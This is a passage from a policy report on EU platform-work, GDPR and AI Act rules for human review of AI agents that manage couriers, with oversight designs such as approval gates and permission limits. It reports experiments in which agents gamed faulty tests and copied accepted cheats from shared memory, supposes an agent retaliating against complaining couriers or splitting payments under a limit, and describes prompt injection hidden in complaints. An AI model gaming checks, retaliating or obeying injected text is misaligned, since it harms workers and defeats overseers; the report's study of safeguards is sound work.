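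Suppose Daria's platform uses 50 account agents with a shared memory. The platform's software accepts a case file only if the agent has tried to contact the courier. One agent sends a message at 03:00, waits a minute and records "no reply". Marek notices and rejects the file, which protects that courier. But the file stays in the shared memory, and other agents may learn from it how to get a file accepted quickly. Their files may go to Marek's colleagues, who have not seen the first one.

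Vaid found that an early chat warning from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced cheating. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. The platform should therefore warn its other agents as soon as Marek rejects the file, before any similar file passes. It could also delete the file from the shared memory, though Vaid did not test whether this stops the cheating from spreading.

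Starting each case with a fresh agent may help too. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

All of this evidence comes from programming tasks with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody knows how often agents that manage couriers would invent one themselves. A platform could test for this by giving its agents a few bad case files in a trial that doesn't affect real couriers.

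### What change should trigger a new evaluation

Article 10 requires an evaluation "regularly and in any event every two years". If the supplier of the account agent releases a new model every two months, it could release twelve versions between two evaluations. But two years is only the longest gap the directive allows, and there is a good argument that "regularly" requires a shorter one for a system that changes this quickly.

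Other duties already apply when something changes, rather than at fixed intervals. The platform must inform couriers and their representatives before changes that affect working conditions, and must consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to "substantial changes" in the use of a system. The directive does not define "substantial", so a platform that replaces its model could argue that its use of the system has not changed substantially because the new model does the same job.

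In Vaid's experiments, small changes had large effects on how agents behaved, which is evidence against that argument. The first three rows of this table use Vaid's figures.

| Change | Why it can matter | Check before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | After one accepted cheat, 96% of agents cheated with one model and 58% with another; with a third, none of 84 did | Rerun old cases and repeat the test with changed names |
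| One new sentence in the instructions | 44% of agents cheated when told how acceptance worked, and 6% when not told | Rerun a smaller sample of old cases |
| A memory that agents share | Cheating rose from 4% to 94% when the record contained an accepted cheat | Test the agents together |
| A new tool, such as one for withholding pay | The agent can make a kind of decision that nobody has assessed | Do a new impact assessment and consult |
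| A new threshold | Lowering it from 80 to 70 suspends couriers who would have kept working | Count last month's couriers who scored between the two |

Reruns need a baseline, because an agent may not reach the same result twice. Suppose the platform runs 1,000 old cases twice with the old model, and 60 recommendations differ by chance. If the new model differs from the old one in 65 cases, the platform has little reason to think anything has changed. If it differs in 180, someone should find out which couriers are affected. Comparing the total number of suspensions isn't reliable, because it could stay at 400 while 40 more cyclists and 40 fewer car drivers lose their accounts.

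The results can also shift when the platform has changed nothing. New buildings can disturb GPS, and customers can become more suspicious after a news report about stolen meals. A monthly comparison of suspensions by district, vehicle and length of service would detect some of these shifts without using sensitive data.

It makes sense to run automatic tests on every change to an agent, and to involve workers' representatives when the results move beyond a limit they agreed in advance or when the agent gains a new power. A full evaluation with the representatives after every edit would be impractical, and they would soon stop reading the papers. Member states may also limit how often representatives can ask for an expert. The Italian authority's order to Foodinho similarly tied a new discrimination check to one kind of change, in how the algorithm used customer ratings, and an inspector can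 easily establish whether that change has happened.

### Representatives for people who never meet

All these duties assume that someone can speak for the couriers. Factory workers who receive the same unfair penalty will probably hear about it from each other at lunch, but couriers have no such place to meet. Under Recital 62 of the directive, platforms should therefore create digital channels where couriers can talk privately with each other and with their representatives, and should not monitor those channels. A platform that gives its account agent access to all internal messages would have to exclude the agent from these channels.

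Trade unions are the obvious representatives, and they have already obtained information that individual riders lacked. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali cites a 2023 ruling by a Palermo court that Foodinho had to tell unions how its automated systems worked, except for parts covered by trade secrets.

A union also has to deal with conflicting interests among couriers. The riders in Deliveroo's top group gained from the booking system, since every session they booked at 11:00 was gone by 17:00. Representatives elected only by active couriers would hear little from people whose accounts the platform had closed or whose applications it had rejected. They could make up for this by contacting a sample of former couriers before each evaluation.

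The directive provides nothing similar for people outside platform work. Suppose a large company's operations agent starts to reject invoices whenever a sole trader reuses an old invoice number. Forty traders each lose one payment. They do not know each other, so each sees only a dispute about one bill. Several kinds of organisation could notice the pattern, though none could fully replace a workers' representative.

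- A trade association could collect rejected invoices from its members, but many sole traders belong to none.
- A consumer organisation could do the same for customers who lost refunds or deliveries.
- A technical group, like the campaigners who examined Glovo's app, could test a system from outside. It would have the expertise but no mandate from the people affected.
- A public authority can demand all the records, as the Italian inspectors did, but can inspect only a few companies.

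The Bologna case suggests a way to choose among them. The court asked whether the harm affected a group whose members nobody could directly identify, and whether the organisation's statutes committed it to defending their interests, but did not ask for a list of members. Under the same two conditions, an association could act for the 40 traders before any of them knew about the others.

An association would still need figures. The company could publish how many invoices its agent rejected each month and how many of those it later paid. If the number of late payments to sole traders rose from 5 to 45, the association would know to ask why, even if none of its members had complained.

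## Who answers for a decision, and who enforces the rules

A union or association that finds a harmful pattern needs to know which company must correct it and who can force that company to act. Several companies may have been involved in Daria's suspension. The platform runs the app, but one supplier may have built the account agent, another the language model inside it, and a third the software that checks her selfie. Her contract may be with a small delivery firm that supplies couriers to the platform.

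### The platform and its suppliers

The directive puts nearly all of its duties on the platform, and under recital 55 the platform keeps those duties when an outside company runs the software. So the platform can't answer Daria's request for an explanation by sending her to that company.

The GDPR leads to a similar result because the platform is the controller. A supplier that only follows the platform's instructions is a "processor", with narrower duties such as keeping the data secure. If the agent's supplier used Daria's support messages to improve a product for other customers, it would become a controller for that use and be responsible to her for it.

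The AEPD holds that an agent's autonomy does not shift responsibility away from the controller, which chose to use the agent. It therefore rejects the argument that a platform did not determine how data was used because the agent chose which records to open. Britain's ICO is concerned that agents make roles such as controller harder to assign. Both can be right, because the platform answers for the suspension in any case, while a supplier's share of the responsibility depends on what the supplier actually decided.

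| Company | What it controls | Likely role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model reads and writes text, and when updates appear | Processor if it receives couriers' data; possibly none if the platform runs the model on its own servers |
| Agent provider | The standard instructions, memory and tools around the model | Processor, unless it uses the data for its own purposes |
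| Platform | The agent's goal, its access to data and its power over accounts | Controller |
| Selfie-check service | Whether a photo counts as a match | Processor, though SCHUFA suggests that its result could itself be a decision |

Suppose the model developer releases an update that makes the model treat a customer's "nothing here yet" as proof of theft. The agent provider installs it without testing, and the platform doesn't rerun old cases. Reviewers then wrongly suspend 200 couriers, who lose €1,200 each. Daria, one of the couriers, does not have to work out how much each company contributed, because the platform owes her a correction and compensation. Under the GDPR, she could also claim her whole loss from a supplier that had broken its own duties and shared responsibility for the damage.

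The companies then divide the €240,000 cost among themselves. If the agent provider charges €10,000 a month and its contract limits its liability to three months' fees, the platform can recover only €30,000 from it. The platform therefore has a good reason to test updates before using them.

Under the AI Act, a platform that uses a general office agent to manage couriers may change the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The platform then counts as the system's provider and takes on the duties of a developer.

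### Couriers who work for another company

Now suppose a delivery firm with 60 couriers employs Daria and supplies her to the platform. The platform closes her account, and the firm dismisses her because it has no other work for her. The firm can say it had no choice, and the platform can say Daria was never its courier.

Article 3 of the directive requires member states to give couriers in her position the same level of protection as those who contract directly with the platform. Member states choose how to do this, but where appropriate they must make the two companies jointly and severally liable, which would let Daria claim the full €1,200 from either one.

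Financial liability, however, does not give her an explanation. The delivery firm may know only that the platform closed her account, so equal protection should let her request an explanation and a review from the platform itself.

A platform could also use such a firm to get around the human decision rule. Each week, it might send the firm a list of couriers to remove and let a manager there decide. The manager is human, but he hasn't seen the evidence. If the platform charges the firm €500 for every listed courier who keeps working, he isn't free to disagree either. National laws could prevent this by requiring someone at the platform to make the decision.

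Germany is considering a simpler solution, which is to require platforms to employ their couriers directly. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, suggested this for food delivery, according to Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026). The paper supports a ban on subcontracted labour. The federal government was already examining a direct employment requirement in May, according to the law firm DLA Piper's note *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Such a requirement would settle which company answers to Daria, but it would also end the business of firms that treat their couriers well.

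### When the reviewer takes the blame

Within the platform, Marek's name is on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has written that people in such positions can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In the same way, the person closest to an automated system may take the blame when it fails and protect the company behind it, even if they had little control over what happened.

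The human decision rule could put many employees in this position. Suppose the platform requires Marek to decide 240 cases in a shift and sign every suspension letter. If the agent's recommendation is wrong in 24 cases and he catches 40% of those errors, he wrongly suspends about 14 couriers that day. With 15 minutes for each case, he would decide only 32 and, at the same error and detection rates, wrongly suspend about two.

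The platform's duties under the directive do not pass to Marek, and the platform would have to pay a GDPR fine for its process. But it could still discipline him, or tell a court that one careless employee had caused the problem.

Article 10(2) protects people assigned to "oversight and evaluation" from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment. The platform could argue that Marek does neither, because he makes individual decisions. He could reply that the paragraph expressly mentions overriding automated decisions, which is what he does when he rejects a recommendation.

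Even if the protection covers Marek, it may not help him much. It applies where people "exercise their functions", and recital 47 describes it as protection from adverse treatment *for* exercising them. That fits an employee punished for rejecting too many recommendations, but if the platform punishes Marek for approving a bad one, it can say he failed to exercise his function. The directive therefore protects reviewers more clearly when they disagree with the software.

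The same paragraph requires the platform to provide enough staff, and that duty may help Marek more. If he had two minutes for each case, he or his union could argue that the platform's own breach of that duty led to the error.

Complete immunity would go too far, since a reviewer who faces no consequences has less reason to read the file. It would be fairer to judge Marek by what he could have found with the time and information he had. He is partly at fault if Daria's message about the back entrance was in the file and he had time to read it, but not if the agent left the message out and he had only two minutes.

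### Authorities, courts and unions

Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the directive "as far as data-protection matters are concerned". They can fine a platform up to the GDPR's higher limit, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A platform with a turnover of €3 billion could face a fine of up to €120 million.

The human decision rule in Article 10(5) mentions neither data nor software, so the words "as far as data-protection matters are concerned" may cause disputes about who enforces it. A platform could argue that labour inspectors, not data protection authorities, should deal with a suspension that nobody considered properly. Member states set the penalties for breaches outside data protection, and the directive requires these to be "effective, dissuasive and proportionate" but gives no amount. However, the directive applies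 the GDPR's limit on fines to all infringements of Articles 7 to 11 without repeating the data-protection qualification, which suggests that lawmakers wanted large fines to be available for breaches of Article 10(5) too.

The directive also adopts the GDPR's system of cooperation between countries, in which the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment usually leads the case. Under this system, the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026, eight years after the first incidents. Fines go to the state, so a courier who wants to recover her lost earnings needs a separate claim.

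The directive requires "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution" for such claims, even after a courier's contract has ended. A court can order the platform to disclose any relevant evidence "which lies in its control". If the platform uses an AI agent, some of that evidence may be on a supplier's servers. If the platform's contract entitles it to copies of the logs, they are arguably in its control. But if the supplier deletes the logs after 30 days, they may be gone before a court orders disclosure.

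Article 19 lets workers' representatives, and other organisations with a legitimate interest, take part in proceedings and act for one or several couriers. According to Recital 61, this allows claims that cost or fear of reprisals would otherwise prevent. Acting for several couriers is particularly useful in disputes about agents, because rerunning an agent hundreds of times is too expensive for one courier with a €1,200 claim, but 300 couriers could rely on the same test. The unions in Bologna sued without naming a courier, but much still depends on national law, so other unions can't assume that they may do the same.

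An agent could also retaliate against couriers without anyone at the platform intending it. Suppose the account agent has to keep costs low, and couriers who request reviews take up more staff time. If the agent detects this, it might recommend suspending them more often. Article 23 of the directive prohibits dismissals "on the grounds that" couriers have used their rights, so a platform could say that nobody had such a motive. Article 22 is broader because it covers any adverse consequences "resulting from a complaint", whatever the motive.

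Daria could shift the burden of proof to the platform by showing that couriers who complained lost their accounts three times as often as similar couriers who didn't. The platform would then have to prove that it closed her account for another reason, and the agent's notes would be weak evidence of that. Member states may drop this rule on proof where the court investigates the facts itself.

### Four countries on time

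Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), who cites a survey by the news site EUobserver. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three because Lithuania's parliament voted that same day. It adopted the law by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to the parliament's announcement, ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*.

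Lithuania only partly met the 2 December deadline that Article 29 of the directive set for national laws to be in force. The Lithuanian changes begin in January, as 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports.

Haász adds that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had rules on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries without a published draft, including Germany and Denmark. Stawiska reports that unions expect some governments to weaken existing labour laws when they implement the directive. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid ground for weakening those laws.

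The European Commission had said that it would check national laws for completeness and correctness after the deadline (Mînzatu (2025), in *Answer for question E-001243/25*). On the day of the deadline, Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president responsible, urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports this appeal and the Commission's earlier help through workshops and an expert group, but no legal action.

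If a government implements a directive late, the Commission can take it to the CJEU, which can impose a fine. Simet and Bacciarelli want the Commission to start proceedings promptly. They point out that in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for missing the deadline to implement a directive on whistleblowers. That deadline had passed in December 2021, so couriers could wait years if their governments respond only to fines.

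The four new laws matter most where they add to the directive or depart from it. Slovakia's parliament approved its law in September (Teraz.sk, *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia*, 2026). The law requires platforms to register their activity with the National Labour Inspectorate and report data such as the number of workers and their incomes and hours (Teraz.sk, *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon*, 2026).

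Estonia passed a separate Platform Work Act. The explanatory memorandum to the bill, *Platvormitöö seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, found the existing rules on algorithmic management and human oversight insufficient. The act requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest those decisions, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026).

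In March, Lithuania's business confederation, LVK (2026), commented on a draft that would have put similar safety duties on employers other than platforms, such as warehouses, if they used automated monitoring or decision-making. The parliament's announcement in December does not mention this extension, though one member of parliament said the law went slightly beyond the minimum.

The announcement says that platforms must ensure proper human oversight of automated decisions. This is weaker than the human decision rule, because a supervisor can oversee an automatic suspension without making the decision. Courts will apply the wording of the statute, not the announcement, so couriers in all four countries should check whether their law requires a human decision or only human oversight.

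Article 10(5) has no exception for urgent suspensions, and adding one would also fall below the directive's minimum. Article 28 lets member states add more specific rules only to protect couriers' data. A national law could, for example, require an employee to read a courier's own account of events before suspending her. Unions and employers may agree on different arrangements for health and safety or for consultation, but the directive does not allow them to waive the requirement that a human make the decision.

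### What couriers elsewhere can rely on

Suppose Daria works in Berlin, where no law implements the directive yet. The GDPR still protects her directly, but the directive gives her much less protection.

The CJEU explained why in *Faccini Dori* (1994). A woman at Milan's central station had signed up for an English correspondence course and changed her mind a few days later. A directive gave consumers at least seven days to cancel, but Italy had not implemented it. The court held that she could not rely on the directive against the private company that had sold her the course. Likewise, Daria cannot rely on Article 10(5) against a private platform. She could probably rely on it if a public body ran the platform, because the rule is clear and leaves member states no choice.

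National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If German law already requires the platform to have a fair reason for suspending Daria, a court could find the suspension unfair because no human had considered it. But it could not use the directive to override a statute that clearly allowed the suspension. The same limit would apply in a country whose new law contained an exception for urgent cases that the directive does not allow.

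Daria could also seek compensation from the German state for a loss its delay caused. She would have to prove that a proper law would have prevented the loss, and the case might not be worth the cost for €1,200.

Authorities also cannot enforce a directive against a private company if their state has failed to write it into national law. The Berlin data protection authority could therefore act against an automatic suspension under Article 22 of the GDPR, but probably not under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive.

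| What happens to Daria | National law copies the directive | No national law yet |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspends her by itself | Unlawful, since a human must decide | Unlawful under the GDPR unless an exception applies |
| Marek suspends her after a proper look at the agent's file | Written reasons that day, and a reply within two weeks if she asks for a review | Access to her data under the GDPR; other rights depend on existing law |
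| Software supports a refusal to pay her €9 | Written reasons and a review | Probably only a claim under her contract |
| The platform closes her account after she complains | The platform generally has to prove another reason | Depends on existing law |

The delay therefore harms the worker most when a human has made the decision with an AI agent's help. Platforms are likely to handle more suspensions this way as they try to avoid fully automated decisions.

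### An agent that works for the customer

These laws assume that a company manages the work. In an invented example, a customer named Nora has an AI agent on her phone that books cleaners. It has booked a cleaner named Ines twice. In June, the agent reads a bad review of Ines, cancels her next visit and never chooses her again, and Nora doesn't notice.

Nora owes Ines no explanation under any of the three laws. A household that books a cleaner is not a digital labour platform, the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and the AI Act does not count private users as deployers. This is reasonable because Nora may choose her own cleaner and can hardly be expected to run a review procedure.

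But if 3,000 households use the same agent and it reacts to the review the same way each time, Ines may lose as much work as if a platform had closed her account. The company that sells the agent is probably not a platform either, because platform work requires a contract between the worker and the platform or an intermediary, and Ines has no contract with this company.

Ines has a better chance under the GDPR, because recital 18 says that it still applies to companies that provide the means for household data processing. If the company keeps one score for her that largely determines what the agent does for all 3,000 households, she could rely on SCHUFA to argue that the score is itself a decision about her. If each household's agent reads the review separately, there is no such score, and the company can say that it only carries out its customers' wishes.

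Ines has more protection if the agent acts through a platform. Suppose Nora's agent complains to the cleaning platform that Ines left early, and the platform considers suspending her. A person there must make that decision, and the platform must answer for it. The reviewer should know that software wrote the complaint, because if 50 agents complain after reading the same review, their complaints are not independent evidence.

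Nora may also need a remedy. If her agent books a non-refundable €600 hotel room for the wrong week, the booking probably binds her, since the hotel had no reason to doubt that the agent was acting for her. EU consumer law lets people withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but not from hotel bookings for specific dates. The EU's revised product liability rules apply to software, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not money wasted on a booking. That leaves a claim under her contract with the company that sold her the agent, and the company may argue that she gave the agent her card and told it to book.

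## Rules and designs that adapt human review to agents

If Daria leaves meal delivery for a warehouse job where an agent similar to the platform's checks staff for signs of theft, the human decision rule and the two-week review no longer protect her, because the warehouse is not a platform. She can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and, once its main duties apply, on the AI Act.

### What the AI Act adds

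The act's high-risk list covers recruitment and the management of workers, so it includes the warehouse's agent. A provider can avoid the high-risk duties if a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for an assessment. This exception never covers a system that profiles people, so the provider of an agent that looks for likely thieves could not use it.

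Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight has to match the system's risks and autonomy, so an agent that works alone for hours needs stronger controls than a system that only displays a score. The agent is also harder to stop safely, because halfway through a case it may already have withheld some pay and written to a witness, and somebody would have to finish or reverse both actions.

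As a deployer under Article 26 of the AI Act, the warehouse must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the agent, inform workers and their representatives before using it, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. Even so, Pape (2026) points out in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the AI Act imposes fewer obligations on deployers than on providers.

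Article 86 gives Daria a right to an explanation if the warehouse bases a decision on the agent's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The warehouse must explain the agent's role and the main elements of the decision.

After that, the act gives her little further help. She might learn that the agent's report was the main reason for her dismissal, but the warehouse would not have to reconsider her case. She could complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, which can act against a faulty system but does not have to reopen her case.

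| | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Platforms | All workplaces |
| Software that does not count as AI | Covered | Not covered |
| Human decision | Required for suspensions and equally harmful decisions | Not required for decisions about workers |
| Explanation | Any decision that software took or supported, if the system's decisions significantly affect workers | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output |
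| Review on request | Yes, with a reply within two weeks | No |
| Correction of a wrong decision | Yes, if it infringed the worker's rights | No individual right |

The AI Act applies only to AI systems. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports on an OECD survey in which most of the tools that firms used to manage workers were not AI. An agent built on a language model is clearly AI, so the act covers agents better than it covers the simpler software that many employers still use.

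Daria will also have to wait for the high-risk duties to apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the high-risk list. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* both give this date.

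Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those is in the postponed part. An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, which would leave Article 86 without effect until then.

As adopted, the act also exempted most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A company that keeps giving its agent new models and tools probably could not rely on that exemption for long. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the act's requirements. They also found in early 2026 that the AI Office, the Commission's body for the act, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

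### Extending the courier rules to other workplaces

In its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law covering every worker and employer in the EU, to close the gap between couriers and other workers. Under its recommendations, a human would always decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, changes in pay and disciplinary action, and workers could have those decisions reviewed.

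This list is longer than the one in the human decision rule, and parts of it would be hard to apply. If 2,000 people apply for a job and an agent rejects 1,950 of them, it is unclear whether those rejections are decisions "concerning the initiation of employment". An employer could argue that only the final choice counts. If every rejection counts, spending five minutes on each would take more than 160 hours. Pay decisions pose a similar problem, because software often calculates monthly bonuses for thousands of people at once. One manager could sign off on all the bonuses together, but that would hardly count as deciding any individual's pay.

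The rule would probably require few European employers to change how they discipline workers. In the survey that Stan reports, only 4% of European firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 67% in the United States. The rule would also apply before the practice spread.

In other respects, the recommendations are weaker than the directive. An employer would have to explain decisions that software "substantially supported", a narrower test than the directive's "supported", and would have "reasonable time" to do so. The resolution sets no two-week limit for a review. It does ask for protection at least equivalent to existing EU law. It also lets workers request a review of a whole system if they have good reason to think it is biased or faulty, which would help with problems that can't be seen in any single file.

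Parliament can ask for a law but cannot propose one. The Commission replied by letter on 10 March 2026 (European Commission, *Quality in employment and working conditions*, 2026). By then, algorithmic management was one of five topics in the Commission's consultations on a planned Quality Jobs Act. The Commission gave unions and employers until 28 September to comment and promised a proposal later in the year (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on it.

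Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to guarantee independent human review. The directive does not guarantee this, since it allows Marek to review his own decision. They also want a duty to suspend harmful systems, and collective bargaining over how employers design and introduce systems. Pape reports that the employers' group BusinessEurope warns against excessive regulation, while ETUC wants a law based on keeping humans in control.

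Some evidence from outside platform work suggests that review changes how workers see these systems. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, studied British call centres where software analyses the tone of conversations. Union representatives told them that the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores and managers could correct its mistakes. This does not prove that the corrected scores were accurate or that the possibility of review caused the difference, since better employers may also offer better review.

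### Letting the impact decide

In Canada's federal government, whether a human must make a decision depends on the likely harm. The Treasury Board's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete a questionnaire about each system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The answers place the system on one of four levels. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, where the effects are likely to be reversible and brief. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are likely to be hard or impossible to reverse.

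If a platform used this scale, a system that imposed three-day suspensions would probably be at level II and could act without Marek, while one that closed accounts permanently would need him. The human decision rule requires him to decide in both cases.

The Canadian approach saves effort where little is at stake, but it sets the level for the whole system rather than for each person affected. A short payment delay may be trivial for most people but cause one of them to lose her flat. The department also answers the questionnaire itself, but it has to publish the result, so outsiders can at least challenge an implausible level.

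Engineers use similar scales for agents' autonomy. An agent may only suggest actions, act after a person approves each step, act alone within set limits, or act alone while someone watches. The AEPD recommends that organisations choose the degree of autonomy separately for each use of personal data, based on its risks, and document the evidence for their choice. The same account agent could therefore read complaints on its own but need Marek's approval for a suspension.

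For workers outside platforms, a scale like this would replace the human decision rule. They could no longer point to a fixed list of decisions that software may not make. Daria's employer could move "suspend for one day" to another level in an afternoon, and she might never hear about it unless the law required consultation.

### Approval gates and limits on permissions

An approval gate stops an agent from taking a particular action until a person approves it. The AEPD suggests gates for high-impact actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as payments and permanent deletion. It also suggests them for unusual behaviour, which helps with actions that nobody thought to list. For example, an agent would have to ask before opening a database outside its normal work or picking a delivery route twice the median length.

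To set up a gate, a company has to do the following:

1. List every action through which the agent can affect something outside its own notes.
2. Decide which of them need approval, and above what amount.
3. Make the ordinary software around the agent refuse those actions without a recorded approval.
4. Show the reviewer the original evidence along with the request.
5. Let unanswered requests expire, so that silence never counts as agreement.

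Limits on amounts need to cover totals as well as single payments. If payments above €5,000 need approval, an agent could pay a €12,000 invoice without approval in three parts of €4,000, perhaps only because the bank rejected the full sum. A daily limit for each supplier would catch this. A gate could also add up small harms to one person. It might require approval once the agent has delayed €50 of a courier's pay in a month, even if no single delay exceeded €11. For Ines, the cleaner, it could alert an employee when the software's rankings have halved her bookings, which would give her a human check that neither Article 22 nor the directive clearly provides.

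A gate does what the human decision rule does, but only for the actions the company selects, and Ines could not insist on one. The approval request goes to an employee, and she will not know about the request or the answer unless the company chooses to tell her. As with all routine approval, people also stop reading the requests.

Permissions limit an agent even when no one is watching it. If the account agent has no access to the command that closes accounts, it can't close one. An instruction such as "never close an account" is weaker, because the model may misread it or a customer's message may override it. Nannini and colleagues therefore want companies to enforce such limits outside the model. Blycha, Myint and colleagues go further in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), arguing that a responsible director could not approve using an agent without a way to limit and withdraw its authority.

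Limiting an agent's permissions prevents some mistakes that couriers would otherwise need a review to correct, but it doesn't help a person harmed by an action the agent was allowed to take. It can also keep the agent from seeing useful evidence. If, to protect privacy, the platform stops the agent from reading other couriers' GPS trails, the agent can no longer discover that GPS is wrong for everyone in Daria's street.

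### The Rule of 2

The AEPD also describes the Rule of 2, a test from browser security that several authors have adapted for agents. An agent becomes dangerous when it can read material that the company doesn't control, access sensitive information, and act automatically. The rule allows an agent any two of these abilities, but requires a safeguard if it has all three.

The account agent has all three. A dishonest customer could hide text in a complaint, claiming that the courier has confessed and instructing the agent to suspend her. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and evidence as the same kind of text. The platform has three ways to comply.

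| What the platform restricts | What happens to the account agent |
|---|---|
| Automatic actions | It reads complaints and Daria's records, but a person supervises whatever it does as a result |
| Uncontrolled material | It can act alone, but only on information that the platform has made sure is safe, which rules out ordinary complaints and messages |
| Sensitive information | It can answer general questions but can't handle a courier's case |

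Only the first option leaves the agent able to do its job, so in practice the Rule of 2 requires a person to supervise the agent. It goes further than the human decision rule in one respect, because the AEPD counts changes to an agent's long-term memory as actions. A person would therefore have to supervise the note "probable fraud" as well as the suspension.

But "supervision" may require less of a person than taking the decision. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity and recommends further checks, for example on whether the data are complete and free of bias. An agent that nobody has manipulated can still misread a GPS trail. If the Rule of 2 replaced Daria's rights as a courier, the platform would be better protected against manipulation, but she would get no explanation and could not contest a mistake like this.

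### Holding one action while others continue

A gate can make an agent useless if it stops all the agent's work whenever one action needs approval. Suppose the operations agent is processing 200 invoices and one supplier's bank details have changed. It makes more sense to hold only the payments to that supplier than to delay all 200.

It is hard to tell which actions are independent of the review. A useful test is whether the company would want the action whatever the reviewer decides. While Marek considers whether to suspend Daria, the agent may ask the customer which entrance he uses, because the answer is useful either way, but it must not give her Saturday shift to someone else, because that makes sense only if Marek approves the suspension.

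Software can apply this test if the agent has to link each planned action to the other actions on which that action relies. But the agent may leave out a link or reach the same goal another way, such as by sending Daria only cheap orders while Marek decides. The hold should therefore cover everything the agent can use to disadvantage her.

For couriers, selective holding would have the same effect as pausing a decision during its review, which the directive does not guarantee, and it would apply before they lost any income. It may create a new problem for other people. For example, a supplier who doesn't know his payment is on hold has no reason to send the document that would release it.

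### A design for the account agent

| Treatment | Actions |
|---|---|
| Run freely | Read complaints, support messages and location records from working hours; ask the courier and customer what happened; draft a case file; close a case in the courier's favour |
| Need approval | Restrict, suspend or close an account; offer a courier fewer orders because of a suspicion; refuse a payment of €50 or more; share a suspicion with other agents |
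| Delayed | Refuse a payment below €50, three days after telling the courier why |
| Barred | Read private conversations or off-duty locations; change the fraud threshold or its own permissions; delete evidence; write a reviewer's reasons |

During the three-day delay, the money stays in the courier's balance. If she objects, a person decides before anything changes. If she doesn't, the refusal takes effect with written reasons, and she can still ask for a review afterwards. The directive does not require that a human make the decision to refuse a €9 payment, so this design gives couriers slightly more protection than the law does. Reviewers spend their time on the refusals that couriers dispute.

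Suppose the agent examines 3,000 suspicious cases a month. It closes 2,000 itself, proposes to refuse 600 small payments and recommends 400 suspensions. If couriers object to 120 of the refusals and each objection takes ten minutes, the reviewers need 20 hours for the objections. Spending half an hour on each recommended suspension takes another 200 hours. The total is 220 hours a month, which two full-time employees could cover.

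Suspected account theft needs a separate arrangement. When an unknown phone logs in to Daria's account at night, the agent could disconnect that phone and leave her own connected so that she can keep working. But if the unknown phone is her new one, she loses access to her work, and the platform may have restricted her account without a human decision. The employee on night duty should therefore get an alert as soon as the agent disconnects the phone.

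Letting the agent close cases also creates a risk that it will clear couriers who write well and send the others to Marek. None of the cleared couriers would complain, so the platform has to compare a random sample of closed cases with the ones Marek receives.

### A design for the operations agent

| Treatment | Actions |
|---|---|
| Run freely | Compare invoices with orders; write code and test it on a separate copy; report faults |
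| Need approval | Pay one supplier more than €5,000 in a day; change bank details; edit a setting that affects people's accounts, pay or access; delete data permanently |
| Delayed | Pay smaller invoices in a batch at 16:00; reject an invoice five days after telling the supplier why; install an update on 1% of phones a day before the rest |
| Barred | Open couriers' personal files; turn off its logs; change its own permissions; pass free text from an invoice to the payment system |

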